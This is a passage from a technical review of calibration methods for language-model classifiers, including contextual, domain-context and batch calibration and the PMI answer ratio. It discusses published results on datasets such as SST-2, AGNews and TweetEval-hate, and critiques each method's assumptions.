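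GPT-2 improved in most settings too, but it had the worst result in the paper. On CB without demonstrations, its accuracy fell from 44.6% to 17.9%, well below the one third expected from guessing. Zhou and colleagues later found that "N/A" can mislead a model on tasks like CB, which pair a passage with a statement. GPT-2's row for LAMA is identical to that of the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3, including the standard deviations. One of the rows is probably a copying error, so I would count them as one result.

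### Comparison with the best possible weights

To measure how much accuracy is lost by calibrating with content-free inputs, Zhao and colleagues searched for the best possible diagonal W on AGNews, using the validation labels, and compared this "oracle" with their own method on the largest GPT-3. The two had similar accuracy at every number of demonstrations, according to a plot without exact figures. But Zhao and colleagues also used AGNews to choose their combination of "N/A", "[MASK]" and the empty string, so it is the most favourable dataset for this comparison.

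Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023) report accuracy on six datasets in *Mitigating Word Bias in Zero-shot Prompt-based Classifiers*. They used no demonstrations and only the empty string as the null input. For each dataset, they combined six prompt templates with many choices of label names, such as "good" and "bad" or "great" and "terrible", and averaged the accuracy over all combinations. The table compares accuracy with no correction, with correction from the null input, and with the best weights that the labelled data allow.

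| Dataset | FlanT5 large: none | Null reading | Best weights | Llama-2-chat 7B: none | Null reading | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 85.4 | 92.1 | 93.5 | 85.8 | 87.4 | 90.8 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 78.8 | 89.1 | 91.2 | 78.4 | 83.2 | 86.7 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 86.0 | 95.0 | 96.1 | 86.4 | 90.7 | 93.2 |
| SNLI (entailment) | 45.2 | 75.2 | 79.4 | 35.1 | 37.9 | 42.8 |
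| MNLI (entailment) | 43.5 | 66.1 | 70.8 | 36.9 | 39.4 | 42.8 |
| QQP (paraphrases) | 65.4 | 77.4 | 82.3 | 51.0 | 51.8 | 66.8 |

The null reading achieved between 71% and 89% of the possible improvement on FlanT5 large, an instruction-trained model, but between 5% and 63% on Llama-2-chat. The worst case was paraphrase detection, where better weights could have added almost 16 points and the null reading added less than one. So the close match on AGNews does not generalise to every model and task.

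The FlanT5 figures also overstate the method's benefit, for two reasons. First, as Liusie and colleagues acknowledge, FlanT5's training included similar tasks, so its scores probably separate the classes unusually well. Second, for the entailment tasks they tried every combination of the valid label names, including mismatched ones like "yes", "potentially" and "incorrect". Few people would write such a prompt, and mismatched words probably create a large word-frequency bias for the null reading to remove.

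### Changing the placeholder

Zhao and colleagues also repeated the correction with nine different null inputs, on SST-2 with one demonstration and on AGNews with none. The table lists all the results, as accuracy in percent, from the best null input on SST-2 to the worst:

| Null input | SST-2 | AGNews |
|---|---|---|
| "the man." | 79.4 | 62.0 |
| "dasjhasjkdhjskdhds" | 79.3 | 64.5 |
| average of "N/A", "[MASK]" and the empty string | 79.0 | 66.5 |
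| "nfjkhdvy84tr9bpuirvwe" | 78.4 | 65.5 |
| "abc" | 77.5 | 57.3 |
| "[MASK]" | 74.5 | 63.8 |
| "N/A" | 74.2 | 64.5 |
| empty string | 72.9 | 64.7 |
| "the" | 69.1 | 59.0 |
| no correction | 66.5 | 48.5 |

Every null input did better than no correction, so the general direction of the bias seems to be the same across strings, but its size varies. On SST-2, "the" added less than 3 points and "the man." added almost 13, while a string of random keystrokes beat "N/A" by about 5. A string that does well on one dataset can also do badly on another. For example, "abc" beat "N/A" by 3.3 points on SST-2 but lost to it by 7.2 on AGNews.

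The paper names no model for this experiment, and the uncorrected accuracies match none of the models in its main results. The test sets may also have been small. The replication commands in *few shot learning* draw 300 test examples per dataset, which gives an accuracy of 75% a standard error of 2.5 points. If this experiment was of similar size, chance could easily explain a gap of one or two points between strings, but a gap of ten points is harder to explain that way, especially if all the strings were tested on the same examples.

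This spread means that a single placeholder cannot be relied on to reveal the model's label prior. Two strings with the same null readings would set the same thresholds and get the same accuracy. The accuracies differ, so the readings must differ too, even though the model and the contexts stayed the same. The label prior for a given context cannot depend on the test input, so by the algebra for null inputs given earlier, the difference must come from the likelihood ratio. Some of these strings are more probable under one label than under the other, and so at least some of the nine null inputs are not content-free.

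The most accurate string doesn't necessarily give the model's true prior, because the most accurate threshold also makes up for anything else wrong with the model's scores. Finding that threshold also takes labelled data. Equal accuracy is weak evidence that two strings give the same prior. "N/A" and the first string of random letters both scored 64.5% on AGNews, but with four labels, quite different offsets can produce the same number of correct answers.

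More recent work on text generation has the same difficulty. *Breaking the Likelihood Trap* (2026) adjusts a model's logits using precomputed reference logits, and compares six ways of obtaining them, none of which was best in every case. Compared with the start token alone, the prompt "Answer:" improved results on GSM8K, a set of maths problems, but made continuations of Wikipedia text considerably worse on two measures of quality. The paper keeps the start token as its default because it is simple and not tied to a task, but acknowledges that it isn't always optimal.

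Averaging over placeholders helps to some extent. On SST-2, the average of "N/A", "[MASK]" and the empty string scored 79.0%, while the best of the three alone scored 74.5%. With two labels, the averaged threshold always lies between the lowest and highest of the three thresholds. If all three had been too high, or all too low, the average should have done worse than the best one. So on at least some prompts, the placeholders' errors probably went in opposite directions and partly cancelled out. Averaging more placeholders would not remove an error they all share.

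*Language Models in the Loop* prompts a model with several yes-or-no questions about each text, such as whether the writer of a comment asks the reader to do something. It treats the answers as votes or abstentions, combines them, and trains a smaller classifier on the result. For each question, it averages the model's outputs over five null inputs: the original three, the word "NULL", and the end-of-text token.

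The correction produced both large gains and large losses. With T0++, an open instruction-trained model, it lowered the final classifier's accuracy on YouTube spam from 95.4% to 92.0%, but raised accuracy from 82.8% to 92.8% on a task that asks whether two people in a text are married. With InstructGPT Curie, a smaller relative of GPT-3, the correction lowered accuracy on the marriage task from 91.9% to 84.3% but made the classifier more useful. Only about 7% of the pairs are married, and the uncorrected classifier found none of them. The correction raised its F1 score, which combines the share of married pairs found with the share of "married" answers that are right, from zero to 41.0 out of 100.

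The correction often went too far for two other InstructGPT models, Babbage and Ada. Many questions then produced a vote on nearly every text, partly because the model gave the same answer each time. An offset larger than the spread of the model's scores would cause this by replacing one constant answer with another.

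## Null baselines for multi-word answers and for changing the model itself

Contextual calibration suits tasks whose label names are single tokens and stay the same for every question. Multiple-choice questions often break both conditions, because each question has its own answers and many of them are phrases. The idea still applies if the researcher divides the probability of a whole answer given the question by its probability without the question.

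### Why wordings compete

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, start with a question from CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-reasoning problems, about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The options are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A model that doesn't see the options spreads its probability over every string that could follow the question. Much of it may go to "Bathtub", which is correct but not on the list. "Whirlpool bath", a rare wording of the same idea, gets little probability and can score lower than "Puddle".

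In surface form competition, different wordings (surface forms) of the same answer split the probability between them. For example, when asked for the most populous country in North America, GPT-3 correctly gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but it gives "Canada" a higher probability than "U.S. of A."

The proposed correction scores each answer y to a question x by

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid d)}$$

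where d is a short domain phrase, usually the end of the prompt. For CommonsenseQA it is "the answer is:", and for questions about causes it is "because". The logarithm of this ratio is a version of pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance:

$$\text{PMI}(x, y) = \log\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y)} = \log\frac{P(x \mid y)}{P(x)}$$

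The textbook formula has P(y), the probability of the answer with no context. Holtzman and colleagues found that the models' estimates of this varied wildly, so they used the domain phrase to indicate what kind of text should follow. On the right-hand side, P(x) is the same for every answer, so the highest score goes to the answer that makes the question most probable.

Suppose "Whirlpool bath" receives a share s of the total probability of all the wordings for a bath. If s is the same after the question as after the domain phrase, dividing the first probability by the second cancels it. With invented numbers, suppose all the wordings for a bath have a total probability of 0.60 after the question and 0.001 after the domain phrase "the answer is:", and s is 1%. "Whirlpool bath" then has probabilities of 0.006 and 0.00001, a ratio of 600. If "Puddle" has 0.02 and 0.0001, its ratio is 200, so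 "Whirlpool bath" scores higher even though "Puddle" is more probable after the question.

The division removes the effect of wording, but it also divides by how probable the idea itself is. If the figure for baths after "the answer is:" rises from 0.001 to 0.004, the ratio for "Whirlpool bath" drops to 150 and "Puddle" wins, even though the model still puts 60% of its probability on some kind of bath. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) argue more generally in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that an answer that fits many questions gets an artificially low score, so the division replaces competition between wordings with competition between questions for each answer.

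### Results on GPT-3, and a doubtful explanation

Holtzman and colleagues tested the ratio on GPT-2 and GPT-3 with 16 test sets, mostly without demonstrations. The table gives accuracy in percent for the largest GPT-3 model on six of the sets. The middle column gives results with length normalisation, which averages the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens.

| Test set | Highest probability | Average per token | Domain-phrase ratio |
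|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 40.2 | 43.2 | 45.5 |
| ARC Easy | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

In the full results, the ratio came first on 11 of the 16 datasets with this model, although the paper's summary gives 62.5%, which would be ten. The ratio also beat contextual calibration on four of the five datasets with figures for both. On the fifth, SST-2, it scored 71.4% and contextual calibration scored 75.8%.

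The failures make sense because the division removes useful evidence. Wrong endings in HellaSwag often read strangely by themselves, so they are improbable with or without the passage. In ARC Easy, many correct answers are stock phrases, so a high probability without the question is evidence that an answer is right.

The choice of phrase probably matters too. Wiegreffe and colleagues note that when OpenAI's researchers tried a similar ratio for GPT-3 with "Answer:" or "A:" as the phrase, it helped on only 5 of 17 datasets.

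Holtzman and colleagues attribute their gains mainly to removing surface form competition, and they tested this by reversing COPA items. An item might begin "The bar closed because" and offer "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". In the reversed version, the model scores "the bar closed" after "It was 3 AM so" and after "It was crowded so". The scored string is the same for both options, so different wordings can't compete. In the original order, changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the answer's log-probability from about −16 to −20. In the reversed order, the log-probability of "the bar closed" was about −12 with either wording.

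That example is convincing evidence for the mechanism, but the accuracies are much weaker evidence. If competition were the main problem, reversing the items should have raised the accuracy of plain probability. It rose for four of the eight model sizes, stayed the same for one and fell for three, with an average gain of 0.7 percentage points. The ratio gained 2.9 points on the original items. Reversal may have hidden part of the benefit by making some sentences less natural, but the test does not establish that competition is the primary cause.

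Wiegreffe and colleagues limit how much competition from unlisted synonyms can affect the result. Those synonyms can have taken at most the probability that remains after adding up the listed answers. If "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, the remainder is 0.10, and giving all of it to "puddle" would only bring that answer to 0.45. Competition therefore cannot change the answer when the remainder is smaller than the gap between the top two options.

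Models put less probability on answers outside the given options when the prompt lists those options. With lettered options and a single demonstration, all six models tested put nearly all their probability on the listed answers. For the instruction-trained models, two demonstrations were enough to rule out any effect of competition on at least 95% of questions.

Accuracy did not always improve. Two base models, GPT-3 Curie and OPT 30B, were most accurate when the prompt left the options out, and the ratio always helped in that setting. For the strongest models in the comparison, FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, listing the options was essential and the ratio generally lowered accuracy. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore recommend the ratio for base models when the prompt doesn't list the options, and advise against it for instruction-trained models.

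### Labels of several tokens

Classification has a related problem when the label names differ in length. A label's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so each extra token lowers it. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (November 2025) calls this label length bias. On a set of Yahoo questions split evenly among ten topics, Llama 3.1 8B heavily over-predicted "Health" and "Sports", which are single tokens.

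Length normalisation replaces the product with its geometric mean, the n-th root for a label of n tokens. This creates a new bias, towards labels whose later tokens are easy to guess. After "Business &", the token "Finance" is almost certain, and it pulls up the mean whatever the question is about. Normalized contextual calibration therefore divides the geometric mean by the same quantity under a null input:

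$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid x, C)^{1/n}}{P(y \mid x_0, C)^{1/n}}$$

The denominator is an average over five null inputs: an empty string, a single space, "N/A", "[MASK]" and "Lorem ipsum".

Here is an example with invented numbers. The three factors are the probabilities of "Business", "&" and "Finance".

| | Finance question | Sports question | Null input |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sports", probability | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
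| "Business & Finance", probability | 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.045 | 0.07 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.032 | 0.06 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.027 |
| "Business & Finance", geometric mean | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| "Sports", corrected score | 0.8 | 3.0 | |
| "Business & Finance", corrected score | 1.2 | 1.1 | |

Plain probability chooses "Sports" for both questions, and the geometric mean chooses "Business & Finance" for both. The corrected score gets both right.

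In this example, dividing the plain probabilities would also have worked, because the last two tokens are equally probable in every column and cancel. The root matters when the probabilities of later tokens also depend on the input. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* shows this by adding a 60-word passage from the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities* as an absurd sixth label in a sentiment task. For a delighted product review, Llama 3.1 8B gave this label a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴. Dividing by the null reading without the root turned that into 0.99. If each word is only 1.2 times as probable after the review as after a null input, the ratio for all 60 words is above 50,000. With the root, the passage got 0.04 and the correct label, "very positive", got 0.81.

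The root has a drawback that the paper does not discuss. With one null input, the score is the plain ratio raised to the power 1/n, so it averages the evidence over the tokens instead of adding it up. In the finance question above, the plain ratio for "Business & Finance" is 1.67, and all of the evidence comes from the first token. The root shrinks the ratio to 1.2. A one-token label with a ratio of 1.3 would then score higher, although the evidence for it is weaker.

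Even so, the method improved results considerably. The paper tested five models on eight classification datasets with 4 to 150 classes. The table gives macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over the classes, first without demonstrations and then with five.

| Model | No correction | Geometric mean only | Null reading without the root | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.6 / 54.2 | 24.9 / 54.7 | 5.7 / 15.4 | 46.7 / 63.5 |
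| Mistral 7B | 26.0 / 49.7 | 16.8 / 48.7 | 4.9 / 14.6 | 36.7 / 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.2 / 45.7 | 33.5 / 45.7 | 5.8 / 15.6 | 44.1 / 58.7 |
| GPT-J 6B | 28.1 / 38.7 | 23.2 / 39.6 | 3.4 / 12.9 | 42.4 / 49.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.0 / 56.5 | 30.8 / 57.6 | 7.0 / 24.1 | 47.6 / 64.5 |

The third column is the paper's adaptation of contextual calibration to full labels (the original method used only a label's first token). It failed completely on some datasets. On AG News without demonstrations, every model scored exactly 10.0, the score a classifier gets by giving every article the same label. The gains over uncorrected probabilities are more informative. With five demonstrations, they are 8 to 13 points.

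The largest gains were on datasets with many classes. With five demonstrations, the correction raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 41.0 to 67.7 on 20 Newsgroups, but lowered it from 83.8 to 78.0 on AG News and from 42.3 to 38.2 on SST-5, a five-way version of the film-review task. According to the paper, the correction is unnecessary in these two tasks because five demonstrations already show the model every label. Results in the appendix suggest another reason, which is that the placeholders gave a poor estimate of the label prior in these contexts. When the same length-normalised correction used the batch mean instead of placeholders, the losses disappeared, and the model scored 83.8 on AG News and 49.5 on SST-5.

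On three multiple-choice datasets, the method raised the average score of every model, though by less. Without the root, its formula is the domain-phrase ratio with a different null prompt. That version lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on CommonsenseQA from 55.7 to 34.7, whereas Holtzman and colleagues saw an improvement with GPT-3 on the same dataset. The models, demonstrations and null prompts all differ, so it's unclear which of them is responsible.

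### Training on null inputs

These methods all correct the model's output without changing the model. In *Prompt-Based Bias Calibration for Better Zero/Few-Shot Learning of Language Models*, He, Long and Roy (2024) change the model itself. They use RoBERTa-large, a 355-million-parameter model that fills in blanks in text. To classify news by topic, they follow a sentence with "It is about" and a blank, then compare the model's scores for label names such as "Sports" and "Business".

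They had GPT-4 write about a thousand null inputs, ranging from strings of symbols to sentences like "A message without purpose." BERT-large then rated how naturally the answer phrase follows each input, and they discarded the lowest-scoring 20%. Slashes and other symbols scored close to zero.

Training minimises a loss built from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. For K labels and the uniform distribution U, it is

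$$D(U \,\|\, P) = \sum_{y} \frac{1}{K}\log\frac{1/K}{P(y)}$$

which is zero when P is uniform and grows without limit as any label's probability approaches zero. For a batch of N null inputs with null readings $P_i$ and average reading $\bar{P}$, the loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D(U \,\|\, P_i) + D(U \,\|\, \bar{P})$$

With two labels and two null inputs, if both readings are 0.8 for the first label, each term is 0.22 and the loss is 0.45. If one reading is 0.8 and the other 0.2, the average is even, so the second term is zero, but the first is still 0.22. The loss therefore penalises every uneven reading, and does so more heavily when the null inputs favour the same label.

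He and colleagues update only the model's bias parameters, which are constants that its layers add to their results and make up about 0.1% of all parameters. ("Bias" here does not mean favouring a label.) Changing them is still more flexible than applying an offset to the output, because later layers can turn the same internal change into different shifts for different inputs.

The table gives average scores over eight datasets of topic, sentiment and subjectivity classification, measured by accuracy for five datasets and weighted F1 for the other three. Fine-tuning here means training all the parameters on 16 labelled examples per class.

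| Setting | No correction | Domain-phrase ratio | Null-input training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labelled examples | 44.3 | 51.1 | 54.0 |
| Demonstrations in the prompt | 55.5 | 60.2 | 64.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 77.1 | 74.8 | 79.3 |
| Fine-tuning with demonstrations | 78.1 | 75.1 | 80.0 |

Without labelled examples, about two thirds of null-input training's advantage over the ratio comes from two datasets. Applying the ratio after fine-tuning hurts performance, while null-input training before fine-tuning still helps a little. Adding random noise to the model before fine-tuning gave 77.6, so disturbing the parameters does not by itself explain the gain.

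Without labelled examples, updating every parameter gave 51.9, while updating only the bias parameters gave 54.0. After fine-tuning without demonstrations, both gave 79.3.

In another experiment, training a model on null inputs for SST-5 raised its score by 27.2 points on a Twitter sentiment task with overlapping label names ("terrible", "okay", "great"). The same training for the subjectivity task, which has different label names, raised the Twitter score by only 0.7 points. Most of the bias the SST-5 training removed on Twitter was therefore probably vanilla-label bias, which comes from the label words themselves.

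### Is a uniform null reading the right target?

Equal label probabilities on a null input are correct only if the labels are equally common and the input is equally probable under each of them. Some of the GPT-4 sentences may not meet the second condition. For example, "A message without purpose." would be fairly harsh in a film review. If it is more probable in a bad review than in a good one, training the model towards a probability of one half for each label on this sentence would teach it to favour "great" over "terrible". He and colleagues argue that null information differs from neutral sentiment, but that does not show that the sentences favour no label.

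A model can also reach zero loss uselessly, by ignoring its input and always giving every answer equal probability. He and colleagues acknowledge this danger. In their experiments, accuracy rose over the first one or few batches, then fell and became unstable. For tasks without labelled examples, they stop after a single batch of 32 null inputs. They chose this rule by tracking accuracy on the full test sets, so the results in the first row of the table may be somewhat optimistic.

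At that stopping point the null readings were still far from uniform. He and colleagues report the variance of the average reading across labels, which is zero when the reading is uniform. On the subjectivity task it fell from 0.195 to 0.112. With two labels, a variance of 0.112 still means the favoured label had a probability of roughly 74% or more. On SST-5 the variance stayed at 0.011 while accuracy without labelled examples rose from 31.5% to 37.5%, so a more even average reading cannot explain the gain. The training may instead have changed which labels the model favoured, or how it responded to real reviews.

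## Domain-context calibration with random task words

A fixed null input such as "N/A" can itself favour a label, and so can a sentence that GPT-4 wrote to be content-free. Fei and colleagues propose domain-context calibration, which instead uses random words from the task's own texts so that the estimated prior also includes the effect of the task's vocabulary.

### How the method works

The method needs a set of texts from the task, but no labels for them.

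1. Pool all the words of the texts, keeping repeats, so that common words come up more often.
2. Work out the average length of a text, L words, and draw L words at random from the pool.
3. Put this random text where the test input would go, leave the rest of the prompt as it is, and look up the label probabilities.
4. Do this for 20 random texts and average the probabilities.
5. Divide each label's probability for a real input by that label's average, and choose the label with the largest result.

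In symbols, with $r_1, \dots, r_M$ for the random texts and M = 20:

$$\bar{P}(y \mid C) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} P(y \mid r_j, C), \qquad \hat{y} = \arg\max_y \frac{P(y \mid x, C)}{\bar{P}(y \mid C)}$$

The method uses the same division as contextual calibration and changes only the null input. It also has some of the same limits. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* points out that it works with single-token labels, and according to *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning*, it assumes that the classes are equally common.

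Suppose the texts are film reviews averaging ten words. A random text might be "never the plot funniest of a it dull with and". It has the vocabulary and length of a review but no syntax, so "never" doesn't negate anything and nobody can tell what was dull. But "funniest" and "dull" keep their usual meanings. Jang, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning*, therefore object that such texts are not entirely content-free, and that their neutrality depends on the task and the demonstrations. Fei and colleagues, who call them nearly content-free, point out that the texts have no grammar and can contain words from every class.

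An experiment by Jang and colleagues suggests that the loss of syntax matters little for the correction. They removed each demonstration from the prompt in turn, gave the model that demonstration's text as the test input, and averaged the label probabilities. On 27 datasets, GPT-J, an open base model with 6 billion parameters, averaged a Macro-F1 of 48 out of 100 without correction. Correcting with the intact texts raised the average to 58, and shuffling the words of each text first raised it to 56.

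Jang and colleagues also consider it unrealistic to have the whole test set in advance, as Fei and colleagues did when they drew their words from it. This is less of a problem than it sounds, because 50 unlabelled texts were enough for a stable estimate on the four datasets where Fei and colleagues varied the pool size.

### Measuring domain-label bias on hateful tweets

Fei and colleagues use the same random texts to measure domain-label bias, the part of a model's lean that comes from the kind of text in the task. They compare the null reading for task words with the reading for random English words:

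$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{y}\left|P(y \mid x_{\text{English}}, C) - P(y \mid x_{\text{task}}, C)\right|$$

Their main example is TweetEval-hate, a set of tweets with the labels "hate" (for hatred of immigrants or women) and "neutral". GPT-J shows no preference between the labels when the input is random English words. When the words come from the tweets, it gives "hate" a probability of 0.95. If "no preference" means 0.5, the measure is

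$$\frac{1}{2}\left(|0.5 - 0.95| + |0.5 - 0.05|\right) = 0.45$$

A correction based on English words would change nothing here, because they already give "hate" and "neutral" equal probability. A correction based on task words raises the threshold for "hate" from 0.5 to 0.95. A tweet with a 0.90 probability of "hate" then scores 0.90/0.95 = 0.95 for "hate" and 0.10/0.05 = 2 for "neutral", so its label changes to "neutral".

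The measure has no sign, so it doesn't show which label the vocabulary favours. It can also understate large shifts, because it uses probabilities while the correction works on log-odds. Moving from 0.50 to 0.95 adds 2.9 to the log-odds and counts as 0.45, while moving from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 2.4 but counts as only 0.09.

Across the 24 datasets, the bias was largest for detection tasks, such as finding hate speech or irony, and smallest for entailment. Among sentiment tasks, it was small for film reviews and much larger for financial statements and lines of poetry. Mostly the same datasets had a large bias in GPT-J and in four sizes of GPT-3, so the association between vocabulary and label probably comes from ordinary English text rather than a quirk of one model.

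### Results on GPT-J and GPT-3

The results are from 2023 and the models are older, so the results matter today mainly as the original evidence for the method. With eight demonstrations, Fei and colleagues report average relative gains in Macro-F1 of 20% for GPT-J on all 24 datasets and 18% for GPT-3 on half of them. In the results for individual datasets, GPT-J's average rises from 48.9 to 59.1, which fits the reported 20%, but GPT-3's rises from 56.7 to 64.3, a gain of only 13%.

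Averaging GPT-J's scores by type of task gives a more detailed picture:

| Type of task | No correction | Placeholders | Task words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment and topic (10 datasets) | 64.0 | 67.5 | 72.2 |
| Entailment (4) | 31.8 | 35.2 | 43.0 |
| Detection (10) | 40.6 | 38.8 | 52.4 |

On detection tasks, placeholders made GPT-J slightly worse and task words made it much better, as one would expect if the vocabulary is the problem. The entailment results fit this explanation less well. Those datasets had the least domain-label bias, but task words still gained 11 points over no correction, almost the same as for detection. Part of the benefit must therefore come from something else, such as a better estimate of the biases from the label names and the demonstrations.

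The contrast with placeholders is sharpest on three tweet datasets with a large domain-label bias, which cover hate, irony and offensive language. The table gives the average Macro-F1:

| Model and correction | 0 demonstrations | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, no correction | 56.0 | 50.8 | 53.7 |
| GPT-J, placeholders | 30.9 | 48.4 | 45.9 |
| GPT-J, task words | 65.9 | 64.2 | 62.7 |
| GPT-3, no correction | 51.5 | 47.4 | 48.0 |
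| GPT-3, placeholders | 36.2 | 49.8 | 49.8 |
| GPT-3, task words | 61.4 | 61.8 | 63.1 |

With two equally common classes, giving every tweet the same label scores 33, and guessing at random scores 50. Without demonstrations, the placeholder correction lowered GPT-J's score from slightly above random guessing to about the level of a constant answer. Without the correction, more demonstrations didn't help the models, and GPT-3 scored lower than GPT-J with any number of demonstrations, despite having almost 30 times as many parameters.

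Task words also helped text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. With eight demonstrations, they raised its average on these datasets from 58.5 to 71.9. When the prompt also explained the task, the gain shrank to 4 points, from 64.1 to 68.1. An explicit definition of hate speech may already reduce some of the bias that the calibration corrects.

Other groups had less success with the method. Reif and Schwartz found substantial gains with few or no demonstrations, but mostly none for instruction-trained models with eight or more. Zhou and colleagues tested Google's PaLM 2 on 13 tasks. Most of these involve comparing two texts, and random words can suggest relations that aren't there. Average accuracy fell from 66.2% to 65.0% for the small version and rose from 75.2% to 76.9% for the large one. Zhou and colleagues describe the correction as subtracting the average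 reading, whereas Fei and colleagues divide by it, so the two groups may not have tested exactly the same method.

### Word source, number and length

Domain-context calibration replaces a single "N/A" with words that are random, more numerous, and drawn from the task. Fei and colleagues introduced these three changes to GPT-J's null input one at a time and published the results as plots without exact numbers.

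Replacing "N/A" with one random English word improved the average score. On three sentiment datasets, correcting with "N/A" made GPT-J slightly more biased towards "positive", and a long string of "N/A"s increased this bias further. The same number of random English words did not have this effect. Using more English words, up to the length of an average text, improved the scores further, and switching to task words gave another large improvement.

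On the hateful tweets, only the correction with task words removed GPT-J's bias toward the label "hate". After a correction with English words, GPT-J still labelled most tweets "hate", regardless of how many words the null input contained. With task words, its predictions became more balanced as the number of words grew, presumably because a few words are a poor sample of the vocabulary.

The right length also depends on the text being classified. Fei and colleagues took the longest and shortest 10% of texts from every dataset and corrected the predictions for both groups using null inputs with different numbers of English words. Long texts did best with long null inputs, and short texts with short ones. If the model's bias changes with input length, this is a problem for any method that subtracts one offset from every answer, because null inputs of average length are too long for some texts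 and too short for others. A researcher could measure the bias separately for short, medium and long inputs, which would require 20 extra runs of the model for each length.

### Is the lean a bias or a response to evidence?

The reading of 0.95 on hateful tweets may mean that the model overreacts to certain words, such as the names of groups that are often targets of hatred. The words may also be real evidence. In English text as a whole, a passage full of insults and talk of immigrants is more likely to be hateful than a passage of random words, and a person who saw only the words might also guess "hate". That guess goes wrong on TweetEval-hate because nearly half of its tweets are neutral but use the same vocabulary. Fei and colleagues suggest a version of this explanation, in which people who build such datasets often include harmless texts that look hateful, and those texts could be a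 source of large domain-label bias.

The correction raised GPT-J's score on TweetEval-hate from 32.8 to 61.2, so the lean was too strong for this dataset, but it may not be too strong for tweets in general. One test would be to apply the same offset to a random sample of tweets not selected for their subject. If the model then missed more hate speech without improving enough elsewhere to compensate, the vocabulary was useful evidence, and the correction had only adapted the model to an unusual dataset.

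Changing the label names doesn't settle the question either. When Fei and colleagues replaced "neutral" and "hate" with "X" and "Y", or with "favor" and "against", it made little difference whether the null input used English words or task words. The lean therefore depends on what the model associates with the word "hate", but both explanations predict this. The original names also gave the best score after correction, so the association that causes the lean seems to help the model recognise hate speech too.

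Mixing the words of both classes can also make an unbiased classifier look biased. Suppose that tweets have 20 words, half of them are hateful, and slurs make up one word in ten in hateful tweets but never appear in neutral ones. One word in twenty in the pool is then a slur, and a random text of 20 words has a 64% chance of containing at least one. A classifier based on the exact frequencies gives such a text a probability of 1 of being hateful and the remaining texts a probability of 0.11. Its average is therefore 0.68 over random texts, but 0.5 over real tweets. The correction would subtract 0.75 from the log-odds of "hate" for every tweet, although no correction is needed. With tweets of 40 words, the average over random texts would be 0.87.

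A researcher with some labelled tweets could check for this by making one pool of words from the hateful tweets and another from the neutral tweets. If the neutral pool also gave a reading near 0.95, the model would be giving too much weight to vocabulary that the two classes share. If the neutral pool gave a low reading and the hateful pool a high one, much of the 0.95 would come from mixing the two classes' words. Fei and colleagues report results only for the mixed pool.

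*Don't Go To Extremes* (2024) offers some support for the overreaction explanation. It tested language models on implicit hate speech and concluded that they focus too much on sensitive groups, which makes them over-sensitive. It used real sentences rather than random words, so it shows that the tendency exists but not how much of the 0.95 the tendency explains.

Reif and Schwartz's leave-one-out calibration avoids mixing. Like Jang and colleagues, they remove each demonstration from the prompt and use its text as the test input. When averaging the label probabilities, they first average within each true class, as they do for their bias score. With 8 or 16 demonstrations, this performed much better than task words and left much less bias. The result doesn't prove that mixing was the problem, because the inputs also differed from task words in being proper sentences. Reif and Schwartz suspect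 that random words work badly for instruction-trained models because nonsense was rare in their training.

Guo and Yuan found that matching the task's vocabulary is often not enough to correct a model's bias toward one label. They examined 45 combinations of model and label names in which the model gave nearly every input the same label, despite eight balanced demonstrations. Calibrating with random task words restored a reasonable balance in 16 combinations, the same number as calibrating with placeholders. Using the average over the real test inputs as the offset restored it in all 45.

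## Batch calibration with real unlabelled inputs

Batch calibration estimates its offset from the unlabelled inputs being classified, as did the most successful correction in Guo and Yuan's comparison. The method needs no extra model runs and no content-free string. But real inputs carry information about their labels, so the model's average output over them depends on the mix of classes as well as on the model's bias.

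### From a batch to an offset

Zhou and colleagues subtract each label's average score over the batch from its score for the input, and choose the label with the largest result. With s for the score and M for the number of inputs,

$$\hat{y}_i = \arg\max_y \left[ s(y \mid x_i, C) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} s(y \mid x_j, C) \right]$$

The definition of s is not entirely clear. Zhou and colleagues introduce it as the model's logits, then average it as if it were a probability, and treat dividing by that average as the same as subtracting a mean from the log-probability. According to their appendix, the experiments used log-probabilities. Logits and log-probabilities give the same answers, but averaging probabilities can give different ones, because the mean of the logarithms generally differs from the logarithm of the mean.

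Suppose nine reviews have a 0.5 probability of being positive and one has 0.9999. The mean probability is 0.55, and dividing by it puts the threshold at 0.55. In log-odds, nine reviews are at 0 and one is at 9.2, so the mean is 0.92, which corresponds to a probability threshold of 0.72. One very confident answer moves the threshold much further when log-odds are averaged, so anyone who reimplements the method has to decide whether they want that.

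For inputs that arrive over time, Zhou and colleagues update the average after every small batch:

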